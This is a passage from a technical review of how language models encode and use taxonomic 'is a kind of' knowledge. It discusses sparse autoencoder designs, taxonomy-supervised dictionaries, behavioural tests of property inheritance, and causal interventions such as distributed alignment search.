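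Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, across many latents, because it is easy to add and hard to remove. They argue that hyponymy depends on a compact set of latents, and that the others can't compensate for their loss. The rates for Llama don't show this difference, since the flip rate exceeds the drop rate by 0.34 for both hypernymy (0.69 − 0.35) and hyponymy (0.75 − 0.41). Also, a pair can count as a drop only if the probe labelled it correctly before the edit, and Diera and Scherp's main probes were less accurate on hypernymy (0.75 at the best layer) than on hyponymy (0.84). If the probe on the latents had similar accuracy, slightly under half of the correctly labelled pairs changed label for each relation.

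The better evidence is the margin, which is the score of the correct relation minus that of its strongest rival. Removing the latents lowered the margin by 0.18 standardised units for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy. Hypernymy was also easier to add and harder to remove in the two smaller models, though the effects were weak.

Redundancy could explain a small change in the margin, but there are at least two other possible reasons. The selected latents include some with negative weights, which count against hypernymy, so removing them raises its score and partly cancels the effect of removing the rest. The margin also stays the same if the scores for the correct relation and its rival fall by equal amounts. Even if many latents do carry the same information about hypernymy, the cause could be feature splitting in the SAE rather than a property of Llama. A direct test would put the edited activations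 back into the model and ask it to name the broader class.

### Dictionaries built for hierarchy

If ordinary SAEs tend to damage latents for broad classes, one remedy is to change the training so that broad latents have to work without help from narrow ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with dictionaries nested inside each other like Russian dolls. Their main SAE has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct each activation by themselves, as must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally the whole dictionary. The training loss adds up the errors:

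loss = Σ ‖a − â(m)‖²

where â(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (The full loss has a standard extra term, and the limit on active latents replaces the penalty.)

The dog example shows why this helps. Suppose the animal latent is in the smallest dictionary and the dog latent is in a larger one. If the latents are separate, the smallest dictionary reconstructs a dog as A, and the squared error is ‖D‖² = 1. If the dog latent has absorbed the animal direction, the animal latent does not activate on dogs, so the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and the squared error is ‖A + D‖² = 2. If dogs are 5% of the inputs, absorption raises the average error by 0.05. In an SAE with an activity penalty, absorption would lower the penalty by only about 0.05λ, and λ is usually small (Chanin and colleagues used 0.00003 for their artificial data), so the separate version now has the lower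 loss.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a tree of features and on a small transformer trained on children's stories. On the artificial data, the ordinary SAE's general latents were inactive when their specific latents were active, while the Matryoshka SAE's general latents stayed active. On the transformer, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and another for female names in general, which stayed active on names that had their own latents. This resembles the case of Babe Ruth and baseball player, since each name stands for an individual character and the general latent for a class these characters belong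 to.

The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and the first-letter task. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a comparable ordinary one. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter, and the ordinary SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations slightly less well, explaining 70% of their variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

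These are large improvements, but the nested dictionaries don't form a taxonomy. A latent gets into the smallest dictionary by reducing the error over all the training text, so common features come first whether or not they are broad classes. "Amphibian" is a broad class but might be too rare to be included. If its latent ended up in the same layer of the nesting as the latent for "frog", the loss wouldn't prevent the "frog" latent from absorbing it. The order of the latents also doesn't show which broad latent a narrow one belongs to. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises the further problem that separate training runs may not find the same useful latents.

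Muchane, Richardson, Park and Veitch build links between broad and narrow latents into the network in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. In their hierarchical SAE, each broad latent has its own small dictionary of narrower latents, which can be active only when the broad one is. If the "dog" latent is in the dictionary under "animal", the animal latent must be active whenever the dog latent is. The SAE still has to learn to put "dog" under "animal", and it may form groups that match no class in WordNet.

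*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing, to choose an SAE's active latents. An ordinary encoder computes all the latents at once, whereas matching pursuit picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. This suits a hierarchy in which each class refines the one above it. After matching pursuit subtracts the animal component from a dog's activation, the best match for the remainder is D.

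But choosing latents one at a time doesn't rule out absorption. Suppose the dictionary contains A and also the merged direction (A + D)/√2. For a dog, the dot product with A is 1 and the dot product with the merged direction is 1.41, so matching pursuit picks the merged direction first, which leaves no residual. The method can recover the hierarchy only if training produces a dictionary with A and D as separate directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* studies what the method does recover on artificial data, where the true features are known, using code adapted from Bussmann and colleagues.

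All three designs could give researchers better latents for broad classes, which would help them decide whether a class is readable. But the published tests of absorption mostly concern the first letters of words. No one seems to have measured how often a latent for a WordNet class fails to activate on its subclasses, although the data to do so already exist.

### Supervising a dictionary with a taxonomy

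In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach by giving the SAE the taxonomy. They built two small three-level taxonomies. One groups 18 animals into six classes (mammal, bird, amphibian, fish, insect and mollusc), and groups those classes into vertebrates and invertebrates. The other groups 18 kinds of biographical fact, such as birth city, into six broader kinds, such as place of birth, and groups those into three even broader kinds.

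For each taxonomy, they first trained GPT-2 small further until it answered all of its training questions correctly, and then studied the resulting model. For animals, these included 25,014 questions about properties, such as how long a cow lives, and 1,126 about the hierarchy, such as "Is a cow a mammal?" The model was therefore explicitly taught the subclass relation before they looked for it. The training questions did not cover the properties of whole classes.

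TaxoSAE is a stack of three SAEs, one for each level of the taxonomy. The first reads GPT-2's activations at the last token of a question, the second reads the first one's reconstruction, and the third reads the second one's. Each SAE has 10,000 free latents, plus latents called slots, whose meanings are fixed in advance. The first SAE has a slot for each animal, the second has a slot for each class, and the third has slots for vertebrate and invertebrate. All three also have slots for the property the question asks about.

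The training questions carry labels only for the animal and the property. To train the class slots, Guo and colleagues convert the first SAE's animal slots into probabilities p and add them up within each class:

score(class) = Σ p(animal), over the animals in the class

If cow has a probability of 0.5, bat 0.2 and eagle 0.3, mammal scores 0.7 and bird 0.3. The alignment loss then trains the mammal slot to be the most active in the second SAE. The third level works the same way. When the first SAE identifies the animal correctly, this method gives the same label as the taxonomy, so the class slots are in effect trained with labels.

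The table compares TaxoSAE with a stack of ordinary SAEs, in which Guo and colleagues matched each concept afterwards to the latent that best identified it. All figures are percentages. In the first six rows, a case counts only if the correct slot is the strongest and leads the next by at least 10%. The last two rows show how often an edit produced the intended answer.

| | Animals: TaxoSAE | Ordinary SAEs | Biography: TaxoSAE | Ordinary SAEs |
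|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-level question, item | 84.3 | 60.7 | 100.0 | 77.9 |
| Lowest-level question, class | 86.9 | 53.1 | 100.0 | 82.1 |
| Lowest-level question, top level | 90.3 | 50.5 | 100.0 | 75.4 |
| Question about a class, class | 47.9 | 22.5 | 69.8 | 61.4 |
| Question about a class, top level | 86.6 | 64.7 | 92.0 | 60.7 |
| Question about the top level, top level | 50.6 | 43.2 | 87.8 | 63.7 |
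| Swap of an item | 43.6 | 40.5 | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| Swap of a class | 27.6 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 12.2 |

The first three rows are weak evidence of how GPT-2 itself organised the animals. Guo and colleagues define all of TaxoSAE's encoders and decoders as linear, so the value of the mammal slot is a weighted sum of the numbers in GPT-2's activation vector, plus a constant, with weights fitted to labels. This is a linear probe, apart from some extra terms in the training. With 18 animals and 768 dimensions, a linear probe could probably learn almost any grouping of the animals, including one that put cows with octopuses.

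Guo and colleagues also trained a single SAE with slots for all three levels and gave it the labels directly. On biographical facts, it identified the items and their classes about as well as the full stack did. The accuracy therefore comes from the labels, and stacking adds little.

The questions about whole classes are a fairer test, because the SAEs' training data included none. For a question about mammals, TaxoSAE selected the mammal slot about half the time and the vertebrate slot more often, so the slots respond to something besides the names of particular animals. But GPT-2 had been trained on hypernymy questions that mention these classes. For questions about vertebrates and invertebrates, the slots did no better than chance.

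### Swapping and suppressing slots

Unlike Diera and Scherp's edits, the swaps intervene on GPT-2's answers. To swap cow for eagle, Guo and colleagues set the cow slot to zero, raised the eagle slot and let GPT-2 continue from the decoded activation. GPT-2 should then answer "What covers a cow's body?" with "feathers". This worked for 43.6% of animal swaps, only slightly more than the 40.5% for the ordinary SAEs. A successful swap shows only that the edit changed which animal the question was about.

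A class swap comes closer to the issue. The question still names a particular animal or kind of fact, but the edit replaces its class. It counts as a success if GPT-2's leading answers include every answer that belongs to the new class and not to the old one. For biographical facts, TaxoSAE succeeded in 41.8% of cases, 25.5 points above the best of the baselines. For animals the gain was only 2.1 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.4 points that Guo and colleagues report across three training runs. (At the next layer, TaxoSAE's figure for animals rose from 27.6% to 54.5%, so the layer they chose may not have been a good one for this test.)

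A class swap may succeed even if GPT-2 did not already use that class. TaxoSAE includes a small network that is trained to predict the answers from the slots, and for a class it is trained on the answers of all members together. When Guo and colleagues left out this part of the training, success on biographical facts fell from 41.8% to 15.2%. The insect slot may therefore put something like a mixture of honeybee and the other insects into GPT-2's activations, and GPT-2 could produce insect answers from that mixture without inferring anything from the class.

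When one item was swapped for another, TaxoSAE's higher levels nearly always switched to the new item's classes. Replacing cow with eagle, for example, changed the class shown by the second SAE from mammal to bird. The single SAE with all the slots never did this, because changing one slot didn't change the others. But the higher SAEs take the edited reconstruction as input, so the switch is a property of the stack and doesn't show whether GPT-2 now treats the cow as a bird.

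In the suppression test, Guo and colleagues turned a slot down until GPT-2 could no longer answer questions about the slot's concept. Accuracy on that concept fell to between 0 and 2%, as expected, because they had chosen the strength of the edit to bring it below 5%. Accuracy on other concepts is more informative, and by that measure TaxoSAE's directions are clearly more selective than those of the ordinary SAEs. It stayed between 91 and 100% with TaxoSAE, whereas suppressing a class with the ordinary SAEs left it at only 43% for animals and 60% for biographical facts.

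It is less clear that GPT-2 needs the mammal direction to answer questions about cows. The edit multiplies the slot's value by (1 − β). Setting β to 1 removes the slot's contribution, but the search allowed values up to 160, which push the activation far in the opposite direction. The edit may therefore have made GPT-2 fail by adding something harmful, even if the mammal direction wasn't necessary.

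### Animals outside the training set

Guo and colleagues also tested TaxoSAE on 24 animals that weren't in its training data, four from each class. Beetle, for instance, had no slot, although honeybee did. The SAEs can't have learned where beetles belong from the labels, so any information that groups beetles with insects must come from GPT-2's activations. GPT-2's further training covered only the 18 original animals and their synonyms, so it presumably learned this grouping from ordinary text.

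TaxoSAE picked the right class for 63.9% of these questions, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary SAEs and 16.7% for random guessing. It correctly classified beetle as an insect, and it classified 12 of the 24 animals correctly at least 99% of the time. The errors were concentrated in a few others, including ants, goldfish, sparrows and owls. Sparrows and owls are clearly birds, so the bird slot seems to encode something narrower or less stable than the class.

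When the method classifies a new animal correctly, it seems to rely on the animal's resemblance to those it was trained on. The animal slots usually matched a new animal to a close relative, such as pig to cow, newt to salamander and tuna to salmon. A class slot trained on cows will tend to respond to anything with similar activations. When the best-matching animal was from the wrong class, the class slot was right only 31.1% of the time, though that is still better than guessing. The method therefore relied on GPT-2 for the resemblance between related animals and on the labels for the boundaries between classes.

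Word vectors built from co-occurrence alone also place related animals near each other, so the result doesn't require GPT-2 to represent "insect" as a class above honeybee and beetle. Training the same slots on plain word vectors, and on a GPT-2 that hasn't been trained on the hypernymy questions, would help show how much of the 63.9% depends on those questions and how much on GPT-2 itself.

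## Behavioural tests of inference from class membership

Guo and colleagues edited an animal's class inside GPT-2 and watched how the model's answers changed. A simpler way to find out whether a model draws conclusions from a class is to ask it a question it can answer only by doing so. The answers show whether the model makes the inference, but not which internal states it relies on.

Naming a class and using it in an inference are different tasks, so a model can complete "a robin is a" with "bird" and still fail to infer anything about robins from a statement about birds. Hanna and Mareček found that BERT could name hypernyms with up to 57% accuracy when prompted for them. If a prompt instead says that all birds have some property and asks whether robins have it, the model has to retrieve the class "bird" while processing "robins", match it to the earlier statement, and apply the property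 to robins. If the model links "robin" to "bird" only in its last layers, or only after a phrase like "is a", the link may come too late for these steps.

### Inventing the property

A model can answer questions about real properties from memory, such as whether robins have feathers. Researchers therefore use invented properties, as in "Dogs are daxable. Are corgis daxable?" The model has to combine the premise with its knowledge that corgis are dogs, which the prompt doesn't state.

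Half of the questions should have the answer no, for example whether corgis are daxable given that all birds are. Otherwise a model that always answers yes would get a perfect score. The wording of the premise matters too. Answering no when asked whether corgis are daxable is strictly a mistake if the premise is "all dogs are daxable", but not if it is the generic "dogs are daxable", which allows exceptions.

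### COMPS and the effect of a distractor

An older test invents the member instead of the property. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, used a made-up animal, the wug, and real properties from a database in which people had listed what they know about everyday things. They compared the probability of the same property after two slightly different texts. A model passes the item about robins and penguins if

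log P("can fly" | "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug") > log P("can fly" | "A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug")

They ran 22 models, from small versions of BERT to GPT-J. The table gives the average accuracy on animals, where chance is 50%.

| Version | Text with the correct conclusion | Alternative | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real animal | A robin can fly. | A penguin can fly. | 67.1% |
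| Invented member | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | Same, ending "a dax can fly" | 59.2% |
| Distractor in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | Same, ending "a dax can fly" | 47.2% |

A model could produce the apparent property inheritance in the second row just because "robin" and "fly" often occur together in text. The distractor removes this shortcut, because both alternatives then mention both birds and differ only in whether the conclusion is about the wug or the dax. To choose correctly, the model has to track which one is the robin.

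Most of the apparent skill then disappears. GPT-style models tended to assign the property to whichever creature the prompt had introduced last, which raises the score when the distractor comes first and lowers it when the distractor comes in between. The two scores are therefore easiest to interpret together. Their average is 53.2%, barely above chance, although a strong tendency like this could also hide some real ability to track which creature is the robin.

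Larger models were more prone to this error. GPT-J scored 26.2 points below chance with the distractor in between, even on items where it had correctly attributed the property to the real animal. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was also below chance on a small subset. All of these models are now old, and they were given no instructions or worked examples. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that examples might have helped, and that nobody had tested how well people resist the same distractors.

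They also worry that models can succeed without the underlying knowledge. When a model wrongly preferred "a penguin can fly" to "a robin can fly", it still got the wug version right 41.3% of the time. In those cases, it can't have inherited the property from what it knew about robins. But random guessing would have been right half the time, so these cases may mostly be noise.

### Is BERT's "is a" transitive?

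Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, examined chains of subclass links, such as humanoid to automaton to artifact. They tested 666 three-word chains from WordNet, representing each pair of words by BERT's final-layer vectors for them in example sentences. To label a pair true or false, they found the most similar pair in a training set and copied its label. This method was right 72.6% of the time on an even mix of true and false pairs.

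For a chain A ⊂ B ⊂ C, BERT accepted A ⊂ C 66.2% of the time overall, and 82.4% of the time when it had accepted both A ⊂ B and B ⊂ C. A perfectly consistent reasoner would reach 100% in the second case. Lin and Ng conclude that BERT cannot make logically consistent predictions.

These results come from a probe, though, rather than from BERT's answers to questions. The three pairs in a chain can have unrelated nearest neighbours, and the method does not force their labels to agree, so some of the inconsistency may come from the classifier. The rise from 66.2% to 82.4% is equally hard to attribute to BERT's reasoning. In the true pairs the second word is always the broader one, while the false pairs join words from two random branches in no particular order, so a pair's resemblance to the true examples may depend partly on how general each word is. Generality is also transitive. If artifact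 is more general than automaton, and automaton is more general than humanoid, then artifact is more general than humanoid by an even wider margin.

Asking the model directly avoids the problem. In Wu and colleagues' tests of ontological rules, GPT-3.5 did well on such questions when the prompt included both premises.

### Having a taxonomy and using it

The difference between having taxonomic knowledge and using it is clearest in models that differ only in their later training. Developers make many vision-language models by training a text-only model further on images with text. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compares seven such models with the text-only models they came from. All 14 have between 7 and 11 billion parameters, and they include versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

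Their main test, TaxonomiGQA, uses only text. It takes questions about photographs from the GQA dataset and replaces each photograph with a written description, which might mention a dog on a yellow surfboard. Where the original question asked about a dog, the new ones ask about a canine, a mammal, a vertebrate or an animal. To answer the question about a mammal, the model has to recognise that the dog in the description is one.

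Each question comes with four others about something absent from the scene, such as fruit. Qin and colleagues count an item as correct only if the model gets all five right, so always answering yes scores zero and random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. One of their scores also leaves out any item where the model failed the original question about the dog. That score mostly measures whether the model can infer that a dog is a mammal, since the model has already shown that it can identify the dog in the scene.

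The vision-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs, most clearly for Qwen2.5 and for Molmo, which builds on Qwen2. Some of the vision-trained models had seen GQA during training, but these two hadn't. Most of the vision-trained models were also close to chance when given the original questions without the description, so they hadn't memorised the answers. The Qwen2.5 comparison is cleaner than the Molmo one because both Qwen2.5 models had been trained to follow instructions, whereas Molmo's text-only counterpart hadn't.

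Qin and colleagues then tested whether the models differed in their taxonomic knowledge itself, using the same 276 hyponym-hypernym pairs. They asked directly, "Is it true that a cat is an animal?", again with four wrong alternatives. Most models did well on these questions, and vision training made little difference except in one of the Llama model pairs.

They also applied Park and colleagues' method to the unembedding vectors and computed the similarities between classes in each model. The similarities in a vision-trained model and its text-only counterpart had a correlation of at least 0.95 in every pair. Each model's similarities had a correlation of about 0.4 with WordNet, and vision training didn't raise it. Vision training also didn't bring the input vectors for hyponyms and hypernyms closer together relative to other pairs.

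The overlap between Park and colleagues' word lists would make even two unrelated models agree to some extent, so the 0.95 is weaker evidence than it seems. A comparison with an unrelated model would provide a baseline. The unembedding vectors also provide little information about the middle layers, where the model might do most of its processing of classes. The direct questions are better evidence, although a model that already answers most of them correctly has little room to improve.

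The internal representations of the two Qwen2.5 models differed once the words were in context. Qin and colleagues measured how much closer the vector for "dog" in the description was to "mammal" in the question than to the nearest wrong alternative. In most layers, this gap predicted correct answers better in the vision-trained model. That model's final state at the end of the prompt also more cleanly separated questions about a true hypernym from questions about an unrelated class. The project page, *Vision and Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge*, reports that a linear classifier had an error of 0.36 on this task for the vision-trained model and 0.52 for the text-only one.

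Qin and colleagues used only questions whose correct answer was no, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting the correct answer. The final state may still record how close the model was to answering yes, which would differ between "are there any white mammals?" and "are there any white fruits?" when the scene contains a brown dog. They point out that none of these analyses is causal. The vision-trained models were also trained on more text, so their advantage may not come from the images.

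### Scores on invented properties

Qin and colleagues also tested all 14 models on invented properties, with prompts such as "Given that all birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The dataset, by Juan Diego Rodriguez and colleagues, covers 44 broad classes and 1,281 narrower ones.

| Text-only model → vision-trained model | Text-only | Vision-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.50 | 0.68 |
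| The same pair, instruction-trained | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 → LLaVA-NeXT | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2 7B → Molmo 7B | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct → LLaVA-OneVision | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct → Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

If yes and no questions are weighted equally, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50, and four of the 14 models scored almost exactly 0.50. One was the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, from a pair of models that did well when Qin and colleagues asked directly whether one thing is a kind of another. It seems to encode the taxonomy but fail to use it here. The failure may depend on the wording, since adding the word "all" to the premise raised some models' scores considerably, and another change might do the same for Llama.

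Models that improved on one test did not always improve on the other. Vicuna's pair was the only one that did not improve on TaxonomiGQA, yet it gained the most on invented properties. Two other pairs improved on TaxonomiGQA but did slightly worse on invented properties. So "using taxonomic knowledge" is probably several skills, and vision training may help with one but not another.

We also can't tell from these scores whether newer models have overcome the problem in COMPS, because each prompt has one premise and no distractor. A model therefore doesn't have to keep track of two creatures. Larger models may also do far better.

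### Recognising a bird without ever seeing the label

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, used pictures to test inference from class membership. A picture of a crow shows an individual crow, and crows are birds, so the picture shows a bird. Xu and colleagues asked whether a model can draw that conclusion if it has never seen a picture paired with the word "bird".

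The system used by Xu and colleagues has three parts. DINOv2, an image encoder trained only on images, turns a picture into vectors. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into input that a language model accepts. The language model then answers a question such as "Is there a crow in this image?" The researchers trained only the projector, so any knowledge that crows are birds had to come from the language model's training on text.

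The data covered 1,216 narrow categories and 53 hypernyms. In the strictest condition, Xu and colleagues trained the projector on questions about crows, parrots and koalas but none about birds or animals. They then asked about the hypernyms, using new pictures.

Xu and colleagues used two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and first tested in text whether they could identify the hypernyms. The models had macro F1 scores (the average of the F-scores for yes and for no) of 78.5 and 88.5, compared with 46.7 for always giving the more common answer. With pictures, both models recognised hypernyms above chance even in the strictest condition. When the researchers replaced the language model's learned representations with random ones, the system still learned the narrow categories but was close to chance on hypernyms it had never seen in training. The system therefore seems to rely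 on what the language model learned from text to infer that a crow is a bird.

The models do not always infer that something is a bird after learning to label it a crow. Xu and colleagues retrained the projector on shuffled labels. In one version, pictures of kayaks were labelled "crow" and pictures of hummus "cardinal". In another, labels were shuffled only among similar things, so pictures of penguins were labelled "crow" and pictures of eagles "cardinal". A model that applied the rule "if it's a crow, it's a bird" should output "bird" in both versions.

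Both small models kept nearly all of their performance when the labels moved within a category and lost most of it when they moved across categories. The exact figures for the larger Qwen3-8B show the same pattern:

| Labels in training | Macro F1 on hypernyms |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within categories | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 50.0 |
| Always giving the more common answer | 39.2 |

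The score of 50.0 is higher than the last row's but close to chance, since random guessing would score about 49 here. Always giving one answer scores lower than guessing on this measure because the F-score for the other answer is zero.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the language model applies the rule only when the members of a category look alike. The projector could also be responsible. To pass training, it only has to turn a kayak into an input that makes the language model answer yes to "crow" and no to other names, and that input needn't resemble how the language model represents crows in text. With ordinary labels, similar pictures get related names, so a projector that sends all birds to one region of the language model's space will probably make the model answer yes to "bird" too. With arbitrary labels for pictures of kayaks and hummus, the projector may have to learn each label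 separately. The language model might then have the rule about crows but never receive the input that triggers it. Comparing the projected kayak with the language model's vectors for "crow" could test this.

A smaller experiment swapped whole categories, so that bird names went with school supplies and each category still looked fairly uniform. The score was 51.5, compared with 57.5 without the swap, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Xu and colleagues take this as further support for the role of visual coherence. However, yes and no answers were almost balanced in this test, so random guessing would score about 50, only slightly below the score with the swap.

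### Inheritance or similarity

Many of these results also fit a model that doesn't use classes and answers yes when two concepts are similar enough. Corgis are very similar to dogs and not very similar to birds, so similarity gives the right answer to both questions about daxable corgis.

Similarity clearly affects the scores. In the simplest version of COMPS, which has no wugs, Misra and colleagues chose some of the wrong animals at random and others for their resemblance to the right one. For "has striped patterns", the right answer was zebra, and the similar wrong answers were horse, deer and giraffe. No model scored above 76% on any set of similar animals, while the worst model scored 71% on random ones. In the study with pictures, the models did better on hypernyms whose members looked alike, but the language model's knowledge of a hypernym in text had no detectable effect. Qin and colleagues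 found that visual similarity between a hyponym and other members of its hypernym predicted the vision-trained Qwen2.5's accuracy. The estimate for the text-only model was about half as large, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that the models differ.

None of this rules out inheritance. A model that uses classes must still identify which class a thing belongs to, and that may be easier for typical members. A test can distinguish inheritance from similarity only with cases where they predict different answers. If all birds are daxable, inheritance extends the property to penguins but not to bats, although a bat is in some ways more like a typical bird. Reversing the question also helps, since similarity usually ignores direction but "all robins are daxable" doesn't imply that all birds are. *It is a Bird Therefore it is a Robin* (Guerin and Chemla, 2023) proposed a test of BERT based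 on this asymmetry, though a model could again pass using only the generality of the terms.

Invented classes remove similarity as a cue. If every wug is a fep and all feps are daxable, a model can't infer from the names alone that wugs are daxable. But the prompt then has to state the taxonomy, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can use the taxonomy it learned in training. Testing that requires real classes, and similarity should be matched as closely as possible between the yes and no questions. Rodriguez and colleagues, who built the invented-property dataset, also intervened on the model's activations to separate the effects of taxonomy and similarity.

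## Interventions on the inference itself

When a model infers that robins are daxable because all birds are, it may be using an internal state that marks robins as a kind of bird. To test this by intervention, a researcher first has to find that state, which is hard because the information may be spread across many of the numbers in an activation vector and mixed with information about other things.

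### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding such states. The researcher starts with a causal model, a simple account of how the answer might come about. For the question about robins, the causal model could have two variables, "robins are a kind of bird" and "birds are daxable", and output yes only if both are true.

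The researcher then takes two inputs. The base might ask whether orchids are daxable given that birds are, and the source might ask the same about robins. In the causal model, changing "is a kind of bird" from false to true changes the base's answer from no to yes. To make the matching change in the network, the researcher picks a layer and a token, and replaces part of the base's activation vector with the same part of the source's:

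h(base) ← h(base) + PPᵀ[h(source) − h(base)]

The columns of P are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and the swap affects only the subspace they span. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts P by gradient descent over many pairs of inputs to make the model's answers match the causal model's predictions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of new pairs on which they match.

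A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues' paper shows why the method looks for directions and not single numbers. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Giving the base the source's value of x₁ should produce "true". But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false", because h₁ mixes the two inputs. The direction (0.94, 0.34) carries x₁ alone. Swapping along it gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is "true".

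Geiger and colleagues also tested DAS on the subclass relation. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace for "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100%. However, they could split this subspace into one part for each word's identity. The swap was therefore importing "dog" and "mammal", and later layers could still work out how the two were related. This is a version of the problem with replacing Babe Ruth's whole vector by Picasso's, since the swap changes what the question is about. (An earlier study of the same kind of task, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), had found that swaps in BERT matched the causal model only on some subsets of the data.)

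### Property inheritance in four models

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether models use the subclass relation for inference. It covers instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and uses invented-property questions like those of Qin and colleagues.

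For each broad class, Rodriguez and colleagues collected its subclasses and an equal number of non-members, half of them the most similar to the class and half the least similar. They did this with each of two measures of similarity. One compares word vectors for particular dictionary senses, and the other, SPoSE, is based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. Splitting the pairs at each class's median similarity gives four kinds of pair. The table shows examples for the larger Gemma model, with the similarity in brackets, followed by the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

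| Kind of pair | Garden tool (SPoSE) | Sea animal (word senses) |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass, more similar | shovel (0.83): 0.99 | whale (0.79): 0.99 |
| Subclass, less similar | hose (0.72): 0.76 | coral (0.70): 0.74 |
| Not a subclass, more similar | spear (0.81): 0.55 | aquarium (0.75): 0.42 |
| Not a subclass, less similar | ham (0.13): 0.01 | rack (0.45): 0.05 |

Similarity alone can't explain these answers, because "spear" is closer to "garden tool" than "hose" is, yet the model was less willing to extend the property to "spear". On average, the four models followed the same pattern, mostly favouring yes for subclasses of either kind and no for the rest, although Llama leaned towards yes for non-members with high SPoSE similarity. When the question was about a different invented property from the one in the premise, the models preferred no at least 83% of the time.

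Similarity still had an effect, correlating with the preference for yes at 0.59 to 0.68 for SPoSE and 0.26 to 0.42 for word senses. The SPoSE correlations are probably too high, because Rodriguez and colleagues made the vector for "bird" by averaging the vectors for birds, which makes subclasses similar to their class by construction.

### Swapping "is a kind of"

Rodriguez and colleagues then used a variant of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. They trained it on 3,000 questions and tested it on 1,018 others. The table compares the share of questions each model answered correctly with its best IIA over all layers and positions. The "hard" columns cover only less similar subclasses and more similar non-members.

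| Model | Word senses: answers | IIA, all | IIA, hard | SPoSE: answers | IIA, all | IIA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A swap with no effect would score about 0.5, since the base and source have the same correct answer about half the time. Swaps at the premise noun did little better, as expected, because the model hasn't yet processed the second noun. Swaps began to work at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in most models and layer 15 in the larger Gemma. In later layers, they worked at the end of the prompt.

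The position of the swap affects what we can conclude, because a swap at the end of the prompt may just carry over a finished "yes". At the second noun, the model has read "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins" but not the property it has to judge, so it is less likely to have a finished answer. It might still anticipate the rest of the question. One could check this by making the swap in questions where the two properties differ, since the answer should then stay "no".

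These swaps are good evidence that the models use something about the two classes to reach a further conclusion, but it may not be a stored value for "is a kind of". The swaps could instead be carrying over both nouns. The source and base usually concerned different classes, so importing only "hammer" into a question about birds wouldn't produce a yes. Importing both "tool" and "hammer" would, as in Geiger and colleagues' entailment task, and Rodriguez and colleagues don't report whether their subspace has separate parts for the two nouns.

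### Can taxonomy and similarity be separated?

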